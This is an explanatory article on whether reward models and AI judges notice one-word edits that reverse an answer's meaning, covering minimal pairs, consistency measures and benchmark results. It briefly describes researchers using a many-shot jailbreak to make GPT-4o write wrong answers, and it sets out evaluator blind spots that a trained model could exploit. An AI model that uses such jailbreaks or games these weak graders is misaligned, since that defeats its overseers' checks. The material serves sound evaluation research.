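# Do reward models and AI judges notice small edits that reverse an answer's meaning?

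## Reward models, AI judges and edits that reverse meaning

Reward models and AI judges are programs that grade language models' answers. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is trained on records of which answers people preferred. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an answer or choose between two, a practice called LLM-as-judge. Developers use both to train new models, rank them and check more output than any human staff could read. The grades are useful only if they reflect an answer's meaning, which changing a word or two can reverse.

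Suppose a man who uses nitroglycerin for chest pain asks a chatbot about sildenafil (Viagra). A correct answer would be "You should not take sildenafil while you use nitroglycerin." Deleting "not" leaves the other eight words and the tone unchanged, but makes the advice dangerous. Nitroglycerin is a nitrate, and *Current Management of Resistant Hypertension in Patients with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* rules out nitrates alongside sildenafil because the combination can cause severe hypotension, a steep fall in blood pressure. *Apparent Non-Response to Phosphodiesterase Type 5 Inhibitors in Erectile Dysfunction* lists nitrates as a contraindication for all four oral drugs in sildenafil's class. On a scale of one to ten, the correct answer deserves a nine or ten, while the edited answer deserves a one, less than the chatbot would earn by declining to answer.

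Language models make this kind of error even when nobody edits their text. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) records an AI answer with the claim that there were "no major interactions" between an SSRI antidepressant and ibuprofen, a combination with a well-documented risk of gastrointestinal bleeding.

### How a reward model gets its scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which people see a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered 64,832 such choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a language model that could already write summaries and added a small linear layer that turns its internal state into a single number, the score. In the usual design that state comes from the last token of the answer, so a "not" near the beginning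 can affect the score only if the state at the last token still reflects it.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$ and that a person prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

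$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

for a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ that means minimising the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and a score of 3.1 for the dangerous drug answer is meaningful only in comparison with the correct answer's score. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the reversed answer's. At a margin of 0, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being the preferred one. The correct answer's chance rises to 55% at a margin of 0.2, 88% at 2 and 99% at about 4.6. A reward model with a margin of 0.2 on the sildenafil pair would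 rank the two answers correctly but rate them almost equally.

The loss may partly explain why a margin would be that small. Its slope with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma(\text{margin}))$, which has a size of 0.5 for a pair with a margin of 0 but only 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 2. Once a reward model can separate most of its training pairs by length or polish, it learns little more from them about single words. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that rejected answers written by another model differ from the human answers in author, length and style as well as in fact, and that the reward model learns all of those differences. Editing one fact inside the same answer keeps the other features fixed.

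Human judgments also limit reward models. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A reward model predicts which answers such people pick, so if they skim past a "not", it will learn to give the word little weight.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the scores to use. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

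$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the charge for drifting away from that starting point. The penalty concerns how probable an answer was under the old model, and has no bearing on whether the answer is true. If the reward model hardly separates an answer from its reversal, the policy has hardly any reason to prefer one over the other. RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Lambert sets it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. RLHF serves mainly for qualities that are hard to specify, where a program has no answer key to check against.

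### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge needs only a prompt, not training on preference pairs. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three formats: scoring a single answer, comparing two answers, and grading with a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the same three. When an edit has reversed an answer's meaning, the judge's task is very different in each format.

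In single-answer scoring, the judge receives the question and one answer and returns a grade. The sample prompt in the *Guide* calls for a whole number from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". Removing "not" leaves the sildenafil answer just as clear, so the judge needs knowledge of the drug interaction and must give the error more weight than the answer's other qualities. To test a pair, a researcher has the judge score each answer in a separate call, then subtracts one score from the other. Rounding can hide small differences, and Zheng and colleagues themselves cautioned that this format may miss subtle differences between two particular answers.

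A common variant replaces the overall grade with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the question. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), a grader model checks a medical answer against each criterion in a separate call. If an edit reverses a sentence that isn't relevant to any criterion, the total score stays the same, however much the grader knows about medicine.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes this format as central to collecting preferences, and single-answer scoring as the choice when someone needs an absolute grade. The order of the answers can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had one model write two similar answers to each question and showed them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict only 65% of the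 time. Those judges are more than three years old, but it is still useful to run every comparison twice with the positions swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Pairwise comparison also makes a reversal easier to notice when the two answers differ in only one word, because the judge can compare them to find the edit. In ordinary use, the two answers come from separate attempts, so the judge doesn't have this help.

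A reference answer gives the judge some of the knowledge it would otherwise have to supply itself. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when prompted to reason first, and in 3 when given a reference solution. The gain is smaller on broader material. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had judges score each answer separately, then checked whether the scores ranked pairs as people did. Average accuracy across eleven open models rose from 67.8% without a reference to 73.6% with one.

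Using a reference has its own risk, because a reversed answer shares almost all its words with the reference. Older automatic metrics, which score a text by its closeness to a reference, had this problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that BLEURT-20, a widely used metric of this kind, gave 0.67 to a sentence that negated its reference.

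Lambert notes that many developers now use AI judges to create preference data. If a judge misses a reversal, a reward model trained on that data can learn from a wrong or arbitrary label.

### Which edits reverse an answer

A compliant answer is correct and does what the instruction or rule requires. A reversing edit changes a few words of a compliant answer so that a central claim or commitment becomes its opposite. The result is the reversed answer.

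| Edit | Compliant answer | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" removed | You should not take sildenafil while you use nitroglycerin. | You should take sildenafil while you use nitroglycerin. |
| "Not" added | The bridge is open to lorries. | The bridge is not open to lorries. |
| Antonym | Nitrates lower blood pressure. | Nitrates raise blood pressure. |
| Swapped roles | The landlord owes the tenant 400 euros. | The tenant owes the landlord 400 euros. |
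| Changed quantifier | Bills are commonly part of birds. | Bills are never part of birds. |
| Changed comparison | Ice is less dense than water. | Ice is more dense than water. |
| Yes for no | No, the warranty has expired. | Yes, the warranty is still valid. |
| Changed commitment | I will not delete the backups. | I will delete the backups. |

The bird sentences come from *This is not a Dataset* (2023), a benchmark that pairs affirmative statements with negative ones. Swapping roles in a text keeps the same set of words, so an evaluator that considered only vocabulary could not tell the two versions apart. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries edited to swap the roles of the people in the story.

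An edit can change a sentence from affirming something to denying it, or the reverse, and a good collection of edits includes both. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) did this in its training data, adding a negation half the time and removing one the other half. If every reversed answer in a test contained an extra "not", an evaluator that simply gave lower scores to answers with that word would appear to detect the reversals.

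Opposites also differ in strength. The plain denial of "this test is always reliable" is "this test is not always reliable", a mild claim that may well be true of most tests. "This test is never reliable" is a much stronger claim, so how far the score drops after one of these edits doesn't show how far it should drop after the other.

Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row contains a statement, "I will delete the backups", that no fact makes false. The statement is wrong only if an instruction or rule forbids the deletion, and an evaluator can detect that only if it has that instruction or rule.

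Other edits damage an answer without reversing it. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, built FBI, a benchmark of 2,400 edited answers covering 22 types of edit. The type closest to a reversing edit is "opposite fact", with 91 answers, where a phrase such as "will have" becomes "wont have". Other types introduce factual slips, such as 1887 for 1987 or London for Poland, which may leave the main advice intact. Others omit a fact that the answer needed. Every remaining sentence can then be true, so an evaluator has to notice what is missing. An average over all these types is therefore only a rough measure of how an evaluator handles reversals.

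Neutral edits, which change an answer's wording or layout but keep its meaning, serve as a control because reward models also respond to harmless changes. *DynaCF* (2026) makes such edits by toning down an answer's formatting, length, tone or stock phrases, then measures how much the reward model's margin over a competing answer changes and whether its preference flips. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which one reward model scored answers to "What is the capital of Italy?". "Rome" got the highest final score, while both "Rome, GA", the city in Georgia, and the correct answer "It is Rome" scored lower. A drop in score after a reversing edit is therefore evidence that the evaluator noticed the change in meaning only if the drop is clearly larger than after a neutral edit.

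A test can also change the question and keep the answer the same. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, paired similar instructions that need different answers. For example, one instruction is about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other is about those in additive models, so "Cyan, magenta, and yellow" is right for the first and wrong for the second. This tests whether a reward model detects a small difference in meaning, though the difference is in the question rather than the answer being graded.

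### How much a reversed answer should lose

The edited sildenafil answer should lose nearly all of its score. An answer that recommends blue curtains and a copy that advises against them may deserve the same score, since the reader asked for an opinion and both give one. Most questions fall between these cases, so people who build tests have to decide which edits deserve a penalty. Doddapaneni and colleagues had graduate students inspect the edited answers and counted an edit as an error only if it called for a lower score. Edits that did not meet this standard but did no harm went into a separate group, whose scores should not change.

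Experts do not always agree on such decisions. Farrow and colleagues inserted single errors into medical answers and asked 12 clinical reviewers whether each error would change diagnosis or management. Two reviewers assessed each of the 117 pairs. They answered yes in 80.3% of reviews, but agreed with each other on only 81 pairs. The inserted errors include wrong doses and omissions as well as reversed advice, so the disagreement over plain reversals may be smaller. Still, an evaluator that does not penalise an edit is not necessarily wrong.

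The original answer has to be right as well. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write their originals and checked a quarter of them by hand. They argued that the quality of the originals was not critical because only the direction of the score change mattered. That argument holds for spelling mistakes, which make any answer worse, but it may fail for reversals, because adding "not" to a false statement can make it true, and the evaluator should then raise the score. The students who inspected the edited answers should have caught many such cases, but only if they recognised that the original was false.

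Longer answers are also harder to test because a small edit can conflict with the rest of the text. Suppose the chatbot had added a second sentence, "Together they can cause a severe fall in blood pressure." Deleting "not" from the first sentence would then produce advice that conflicts with its own explanation. An evaluator could mark the answer down for incoherence without any knowledge of either drug. It could also treat the missing word as a typing error, as a human reader might, and grade the answer as if the word were there. Reversing every sentence to match removes the conflict but requires a larger edit, and the evaluator then needs either knowledge of the subject or a source to check against.

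## How minimal pairs measure sensitivity

A single sildenafil pair can show that an evaluator missed one reversal. Estimating how often it misses reversals requires many pairs, a rule for counting successes, and some safeguard against evaluators that get the pairs right for the wrong reason. Minimal pairs come from linguistics, where they are two words that differ in one sound and mean different things, like "pat" and "bat". Researchers later built similar pairs from whole texts to test classifiers, translation systems and automatic metrics.

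### Shortcuts and contrast sets

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so any accidental pattern in one is also in the other. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call these patterns systematic gaps. One of their examples is SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI pairs where one sentence follows from the other, but they often appear in contradictions. So a model can earn points by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds "cat", without comparing the sentences.

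Their remedy is to have experts change a test item slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes too. Most of the words stay the same, so the accidental pattern remains, and a model that relies on it gets the edited item wrong. In a dataset of arguments, for example, they changed the claim "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school", so an argument that had opposed the claim then supported it. In questions about numbers, they changed "shortest" to "longest".

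A contrast set for an item $x$ is a sample of nearby items with their correct answers,

$$C(x) \subset \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\},$$

where $d$ is a distance between texts. No formula for $d$ captures what people mean by a small change, so the experts used their own judgment. They chose which phenomena to test beforehand and edited without a model running, because an editor who watches one model's mistakes tends to produce a test of that model's quirks. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours of work per thousand.

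The score for these sets is consistency. For $N$ sets,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\prod_{(x',y') \in C_k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x') = y'\big],$$

where $\hat y(x')$ is the model's answer and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. One wrong answer makes the whole product zero, so a set counts only if the model gets the original and every edit right. A model that classified film reviews as positive or negative scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and got both versions right for 77.8%. On sentences about pairs of photographs, another model fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, with a consistency of 30.1%. People did about as well on edited film reviews as on the originals (93.9% and 94.3%), so the edits had not simply made the task harder.

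Larger sets are harder to pass. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each item, would be consistent on 81% of sets of two but only 59% of sets of five, so two consistency scores are comparable only if the sets are the same size. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". Failing a set shows that the model is wrong near that item, but passing doesn't show that it would handle all other small edits.

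In *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) applied the method to negation. They collected 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contained a negation, and had crowdworkers rewrite each passage in three ways. One rewrite kept the meaning, one changed what the negation applied to, and one removed the negation. The best model answered 73.3% of questions correctly, but its consistency, the share of questions it got right for all four versions of the passage, was only 42.2%. People scored 91.9% on accuracy and 81.6% on consistency. Always giving the most common answer got 47.8% of questions right, with a consistency of 1.4%. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* therefore treats consistency as the more important measure.

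The same study separated edits that should change the answer from edits that should not. When the best model had answered correctly on the original passage, it was right 91.0% of the time if moving the negation left the answer the same, but only 63.2% of the time if the answer changed. Much of its apparent stability came from repeating its earlier answer. The models date from 2022 and answered questions rather than grading answers, but an evaluator can fail in the same way by giving both versions the same score.

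### Measures for an evaluator

Because evaluators produce scores or preferences instead of class labels, they need slightly different measures. For a prompt $x_i$, let $y_i^{+}$ be the compliant answer and $y_i^{-}$ the reversed answer. Pair accuracy is the share of the $n$ pairs with a positive margin $m_i$:

$$m_i = r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-}), \qquad \text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[m_i > 0].$$

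Pair accuracy does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it can be used to compare a reward model with a judge that grades from 1 to 10. Random scoring gives 50%. Pair accuracy does not reflect the size of the margin, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10.

Pair accuracy also doesn't show how scores compare across prompts. Suppose an evaluator gives the compliant and reversed answers 9 and 8 on one question, and 5 and 4 on another. Its pair accuracy is 100%, but the reversed answer to the first question outscores the compliant answer to the second. A developer could not set a single cut-off score that keeps both compliant answers and discards both reversed ones. ROC AUC detects this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen compliant answer outscores a randomly chosen reversed one, whichever prompts they belong to. Here the compliant answer scores higher in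 three of the four combinations, so the AUC is 75%.

The mean margin shows the size of the effect, but a few large values can dominate it. Ten pairs with a margin of 1 have the same mean as nine pairs with a margin of 0 and one with a margin of 10. The margin's units also differ between evaluators. Margins from reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can be converted into preference probabilities, but a judge's grades from 1 to 10 don't provide these.

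The miss rate is the share of harmful edits after which the evaluator neither lowers the score nor prefers the original. With numerical scores,

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[m_i \le 0],$$

which is 1 minus pair accuracy if a tie counts as a failure. Ties are common when a judge gives whole-number grades. Say a judge lowers its grade for 60 of 100 reversed answers, leaves it unchanged for 30 and raises it for 10. The miss rate is 40% and pair accuracy is 60%, though a researcher who gave half credit for ties would report 75%. The miss rate doesn't distinguish the 30 reversals that had no effect from the 10 that the judge rewarded. It also ignores false alarms, so a judge that lowered its grade after any edit at all would have a perfect miss rate of zero.

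Neutral edits expose that judge. If $\tilde y_i$ is the compliant answer after a neutral edit, the relative margin is

$$\text{relative margin} = \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i \big|r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, \tilde y_i)\big|}.$$

A value near 1 means that reversing the advice lowers an answer's score by about as much as changing its layout or wording shifts it. A stricter version counts the pairs in which the margin is larger than the neutral change. If both edits shifted the score randomly by similar amounts, about a quarter of pairs would pass. Both versions depend on the choice of neutral edits. Reformatting a whole answer may shift its score far more than replacing one word with a synonym, so the fairest control changes about as many words as the reversing edit.

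### What the method found on earlier metrics

The older automatic metrics, which compare a text with a source or a reference, show how the sensitivity measures work in practice. Their failures are not evidence about current evaluators, because these metrics are neither reward models nor AI judges.

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) sets five conditions that a metric of factual accuracy should meet, including that its score should fall as a summary becomes less accurate. The study used a program to insert up to three errors, including swapped names and negated verbs, into news and dialogue summaries. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with its source, rose instead of falling on one-sentence BBC summaries when the errors did not involve names or other entities. It averaged 10.61 for the original summaries and 10.76, 10.86 and 10.92 at the three error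 levels, probably because negating a verb adds words such as "did not" that articles often contain. These averages understate the effect of an edit, because the program altered only 48% of the summaries at the first level and 85% at the third.

In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested twelve metrics on 889 minimal pairs. Human annotators made each pair by adding one error to a news summary. The table gives three metrics' results on the 693 pairs for which annotators had to produce a particular type of error.

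| Metric | Pair accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| Q² | 65.7% | 64.2% |

BARTScore, which measures how probable a summary is according to a language model, had the best pair accuracy but only the fifth-best AUC. It usually gave the version with an error a lower score, but its scores varied so much between articles that many bad summaries still outscored good ones. Q², which generates questions from a summary and checks the answers against the source, ranked second to last on pair accuracy but second on AUC.

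Some small edits were harder to detect than others. When an annotator changed "urged" to "discouraged", all twelve metrics lowered their scores. When another changed "has signed" to "is considering signing" in a sentence about a footballer's contract, only eight did.

High pair accuracy can also hide a weak response to meaning. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, edited machine translations in 35 ways and tested 14 metrics. To compare metrics with different scales, they divided the loss from each edit by the loss from deleting the whole translation:

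$$z_i = \frac{s(t_i) - s(t_i')}{s(t_i) - s(\text{empty})},$$

where $s$ is the metric's score, $t_i$ the translation and $t_i'$ the edited copy. BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representations of their words, ranked the original higher in 98.1% of the pairs with critical errors. Yet a wrong number cost a translation only 0.044 of the loss from deleting it. Negation cost 0.21, the highest value for any metric in the original study according to *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. Putting the whole sentence in lower case cost 0.33. BERTScore almost always ranked these pairs correctly, but on average it lost more over capital letters than over a reversed claim.

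In the negation study, researchers tried to fix this weakness through training. They assembled CANNOT, a set of 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. They labelled the negations 0 and the paraphrases 1, added human-rated translations, and used the mixture to train a small version of BLEURT, a metric that predicts human ratings. The resulting metric, NegBLEURT, had a sensitivity of 0.93 on DEMETR's negation edits, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20, so negating a translation lowered its NegBLEURT score nearly as much as deleting it.

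The improvement did not extend to every serious error. NegBLEURT's sensitivity to wrong numbers was 0.09, compared with 0.05 for BLEURT-20. Shuffling all the words in a sentence lowered its score by only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for BLEURT-20. NegBLEURT was built from a smaller model, which may account for some of that difference. Still, a test made only of negations would have ranked NegBLEURT far above BLEURT-20 without showing that NegBLEURT barely reacted to scrambled text.

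### Crossing truth with polarity

Most of DEMETR's negation edits turn an affirmative sentence into a negative one, so a metric that only penalised the word "not" would do very well on them.

The control is to include true and false statements of both polarities:

| | Affirmative | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| True | Whales are mammals. | Whales are not fish. |
| False | Whales are fish. | Whales are not mammals. |

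Reversing "Whales are mammals" adds "not", and reversing "Whales are not fish" removes it, which gives a set of two minimal pairs. An evaluator that only penalises "not" gets the first pair right and the second wrong. Across many such sets, it would score 100% on reversals that add "not" and 0% on those that remove it, so its pair accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets both pairs right, would be 0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Consistency well below 25% is therefore a sign of bias rather than noise.

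If the test had used 90 reversals that add "not" and 10 that remove it, the same evaluator would have scored 90%.

The margins reveal how much of the score comes from each source. Suppose an evaluator adds $t$ points for a true statement and subtracts $d$ points for "not". The two margins are then

$$m_{\text{add}} = t + d, \qquad m_{\text{remove}} = t - d,$$

and solving for the two unknowns gives

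$$t = \frac{m_{\text{add}} + m_{\text{remove}}}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{m_{\text{add}} - m_{\text{remove}}}{2}.$$

With margins of 1.5 and −0.5, the evaluator adds 0.5 points for truth and subtracts 1 point for "not". Because the penalty is larger, it scores "Whales are fish" higher than "Whales are not fish". Real scores won't follow the formula exactly, since truth and negation can interact, but a large gap between the two margins is a warning that the evaluator may be reacting to the word "not" itself.

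Training data needs the same balance. The CANNOT dataset contains each pair in both orders, so a negated sentence is sometimes the candidate and sometimes the reference. A metric trained on it can't succeed by giving a low score to every candidate that contains "not".

Antonyms need the same control, because an evaluator may favour "safe" over "dangerous" or "lower" over "raise" regardless of the facts. When the answers are commitments, a researcher can keep them fixed and change the instruction, much as Shen and colleagues changed the question. "I will delete the backups" complies with an instruction to delete them and violates an instruction to keep them, and the reverse is true of "I will not delete the backups". An evaluator that always prefers the cautious sentence gets one of the two cases wrong.

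### How many pairs a test needs

A perfect score on a few pairs is weak evidence. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that fit an observed result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent pairs, its lower bound is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If the evaluator passes every pair, $\hat p = 1$ and the expression simplifies to $n/(n + z^2)$. Ten passes out of ten therefore give a lower bound of $10/13.84$, or about 72%. An evaluator that misses a quarter of all reversals could easily produce that result. The bound is 89% after 30 straight passes and 96% after 100, and it takes 381 to reach 99%.

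Results for a single type of edit are often imprecise because they come from few pairs. When BUMP's annotators could choose their own errors, only 17 of the 196 they wrote changed a verb or other predicate using information from the article. BARTScore got 14 of those 17 right (82.4%), with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 94%. FBI has 91 "opposite fact" answers, but a miss rate of 50% on them would still have an interval from about 40% to 60%.

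The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but several edits of the same answer are not. BUMP's 693 pairs with assigned error types come from only 100 articles, so they contain less information than 693 pairs from separate articles would. Adding articles usually helps more than adding edits to the same ones. Measuring consistency takes even more pairs, since 100 minimal pairs make only 50 truth-by-polarity sets.

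### Edits that spoil a pair

Some edits do not reverse the part of the text that matters. In CondaQA, removing a negation changed the correct answer for only 77.7% of the questions. A researcher who assumed that every answer should change would have marked a flawless model wrong on more than a fifth of them. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had a language model insert errors into long answers and found the same problem in an answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate. The edits changed some of the wording but preserved the meaning, so the test would have counted a miss for an evaluator that correctly kept its score the same.

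Awkward wording has the opposite effect, because an evaluator can lower its score for the grammar alone. One BUMP annotator changed "St Louis was hit Tuesday by flash floods" to "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods", which is ungrammatical and means almost the same thing. Programs make such mistakes too. The negation tool behind CANNOT can remove "not" from "I have not yet been there" but leave "yet" in place.

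Ravichander and colleagues checked for awkwardness in two ways. They trained a classifier to guess from a passage alone which kind of edit it had undergone, and the classifier did only slightly better than chance. They also found that original and edited passages were similarly predictable to a language model. Neither check proves that every edit is natural, but both take little effort, and a test of evaluators could use them before scoring begins.

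Editing one detail in a long answer can make the answer contradict itself. In one example from Gharsallah and colleagues, the original answer states that the United States adopted its Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776, and that Congress had voted for independence two days earlier, on July 2. The first edit changes only July 4 to August 5. A judge that knows no American history could find the error by arithmetic, since July 2 is not two days before August 5. To prevent such clues, CondaQA's crowdworkers were told to make the rest of the passage consistent with each edit.

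Researchers often have language models write the edits because people are slow and expensive. Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether this lowers quality by showing two evaluators machine-written and expert-written versions side by side, without revealing which was which. Of the 80 comparisons, 82.5% showed no clear preference, and the rest slightly favoured the machine-written versions. However, the evaluators' agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.113 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result suggests that the machine-written edits had no obvious defects, but evaluators who agree so little may have missed subtle ones.

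Even well-made edits may differ from the errors that models make. Metrics mostly had an AUC of 50–70% on BUMP, compared with 70–84% on a similar set of summaries whose errors came from models. GO FIGURE found the opposite pattern for a metric called FEQA. Its score fell steadily as the researchers inserted errors into BBC summaries, but had almost no correlation (0.04) with the number of errors in 250 model-written summaries. A good result on edited answers therefore needs to be checked on errors that models make.

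### Forced choices and ordinary behaviour

A model's choice between the two fixed texts in a minimal pair may not predict what it writes when it generates text freely. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) demonstrated this with English–German translation systems in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*. They tested a deliberately implausible hypothesis, that the systems overuse the vague noun "Ding" ("thing"). For each German sentence, they made a copy with "Ding" in place of a noun, then checked which version the system assigned a higher probability.

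A small translation system, trained to imitate a larger one, preferred the correct sentence in 94.7% of pairs. In real translations it almost never wrote "Ding" by mistake, although the other 5.3% of pairs seem to suggest that it sometimes would. The researchers traced this discrepancy to the test sentences, which human translators had written and which the system would have been unlikely to produce. When they rebuilt the pairs from machine translations, the system preferred the correct sentence in 98.7% of them.

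The choice of sentences mattered even more for negation. When the edit deleted "nicht" ("not"), the small system preferred the correct version in 87.9% of the pairs based on human translations and 98.8% of those based on machine translations. The results on human translations suggest a serious weakness with negation, but those on machine translations suggest that such errors are rare. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend using machine translations to predict a system's normal output, though they still see a use for human translations in testing how it handles unusual text.

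Part of this problem doesn't apply to reward models, because RLHF uses their scores directly and they don't have to write anything. Pairs made from the policy's own answers are still a better guide than pairs made from textbook sentences. For an AI judge, the test should also use the same format as the real task, since a one-word reversal is easier to notice when the two versions are shown side by side.

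A model that passes a minimal pair may still score the worse answer higher when the two answers also differ in style. For example, if a reward model takes 0.2 points off for dangerous advice and adds 0.5 for a tidy list, it will pass the minimal pair but score the dangerous answer higher when only that answer has a tidy list.

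## Tests of reward models on small changes of meaning

Researchers have rarely tested reward models by deleting a "not". They have instead swapped the people in a story, inserted wrong facts, changed the question or reworded the answer. Most have reported which answer scored higher, but not by how much.

### Swapped roles and human corrections

The oldest of these tests gave some of the best results. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in summaries of Reddit posts, then checked whether their reward models scored the original summary higher. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did so in 97.4% of pairs, and the smaller one, with 1.3 billion, in 93.1%. The task favoured the models because the prompt included the whole post, which showed who did what, whereas the sildenafil question contains nothing that reveals the answer. The models had also been trained on tens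 of thousands of comparisons between summaries of similar posts.

Labelers also improved existing summaries with small edits, and other labelers then chose between the two versions without knowing which one was edited. The 6.7B model preferred the edited version in 83.7% of pairs, and people did in 85.6%. But the model favored longer summaries more than people did. When the edit made a summary longer, the model preferred it 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%. When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred it only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. A bias like this would help a reward model detect a reversal that removes "not" and hinder it when the reversal adds "not", though a single word probably makes little difference.

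A few of the edits nearly reverse the meaning. In a summary about a crush, a labeler changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her", and the score rose by 0.64. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that margin gives the corrected summary only a 65% chance of being preferred, although the unedited summary said the opposite of what the writer felt. In another summary, replacing "loved" with "liked" raised the score more, by 0.82. The researchers drew these examples at random from small edits that had changed the score by more than 0.5, so the typical small edit probably had less effect.

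A reward model can be very good at detecting swapped roles and still sometimes prefer text that any reader would find worse. When the same models compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice, the 6.7B model preferred the single title in only 58.4% of pairs, while the 1.3B model did so in 84.6%. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories, the 1.3B model usually preferred summaries with a pointless "What should I do?" at the end. It chose the version without the question in only 34.3% of pairs, compared with 74.5% for the 6.7B model.

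### Wrong facts in three styles

Chatbots often answer questions without a source text, so a reward model has to rely on facts it learned in training to judge the answers. Earlier benchmarks usually paired a strong language model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could pick the better answer by style alone. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both answers in most of its pairs.

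In their opening example, a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the one caused by the error.

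The benchmark has four domains, and they differ in how closely their pairs resemble that example:

- **Chat.** GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers then used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt filled with examples of the unwanted behaviour, to make it insert factual errors. Annotators checked both versions and discarded the pair if either check failed. Fewer than 200 of 519 prompts survived.
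- **Mathematics and code.** GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt, using answer keys and unit tests to tell them apart. The two attempts can differ from beginning to end.
- **Safety.** One answer refuses a request and the other complies. For harmful requests, the compliant text came from a second model without safety training.

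Only the chat pairs resemble minimal pairs, and their errors are wrong facts more often than outright reversals.

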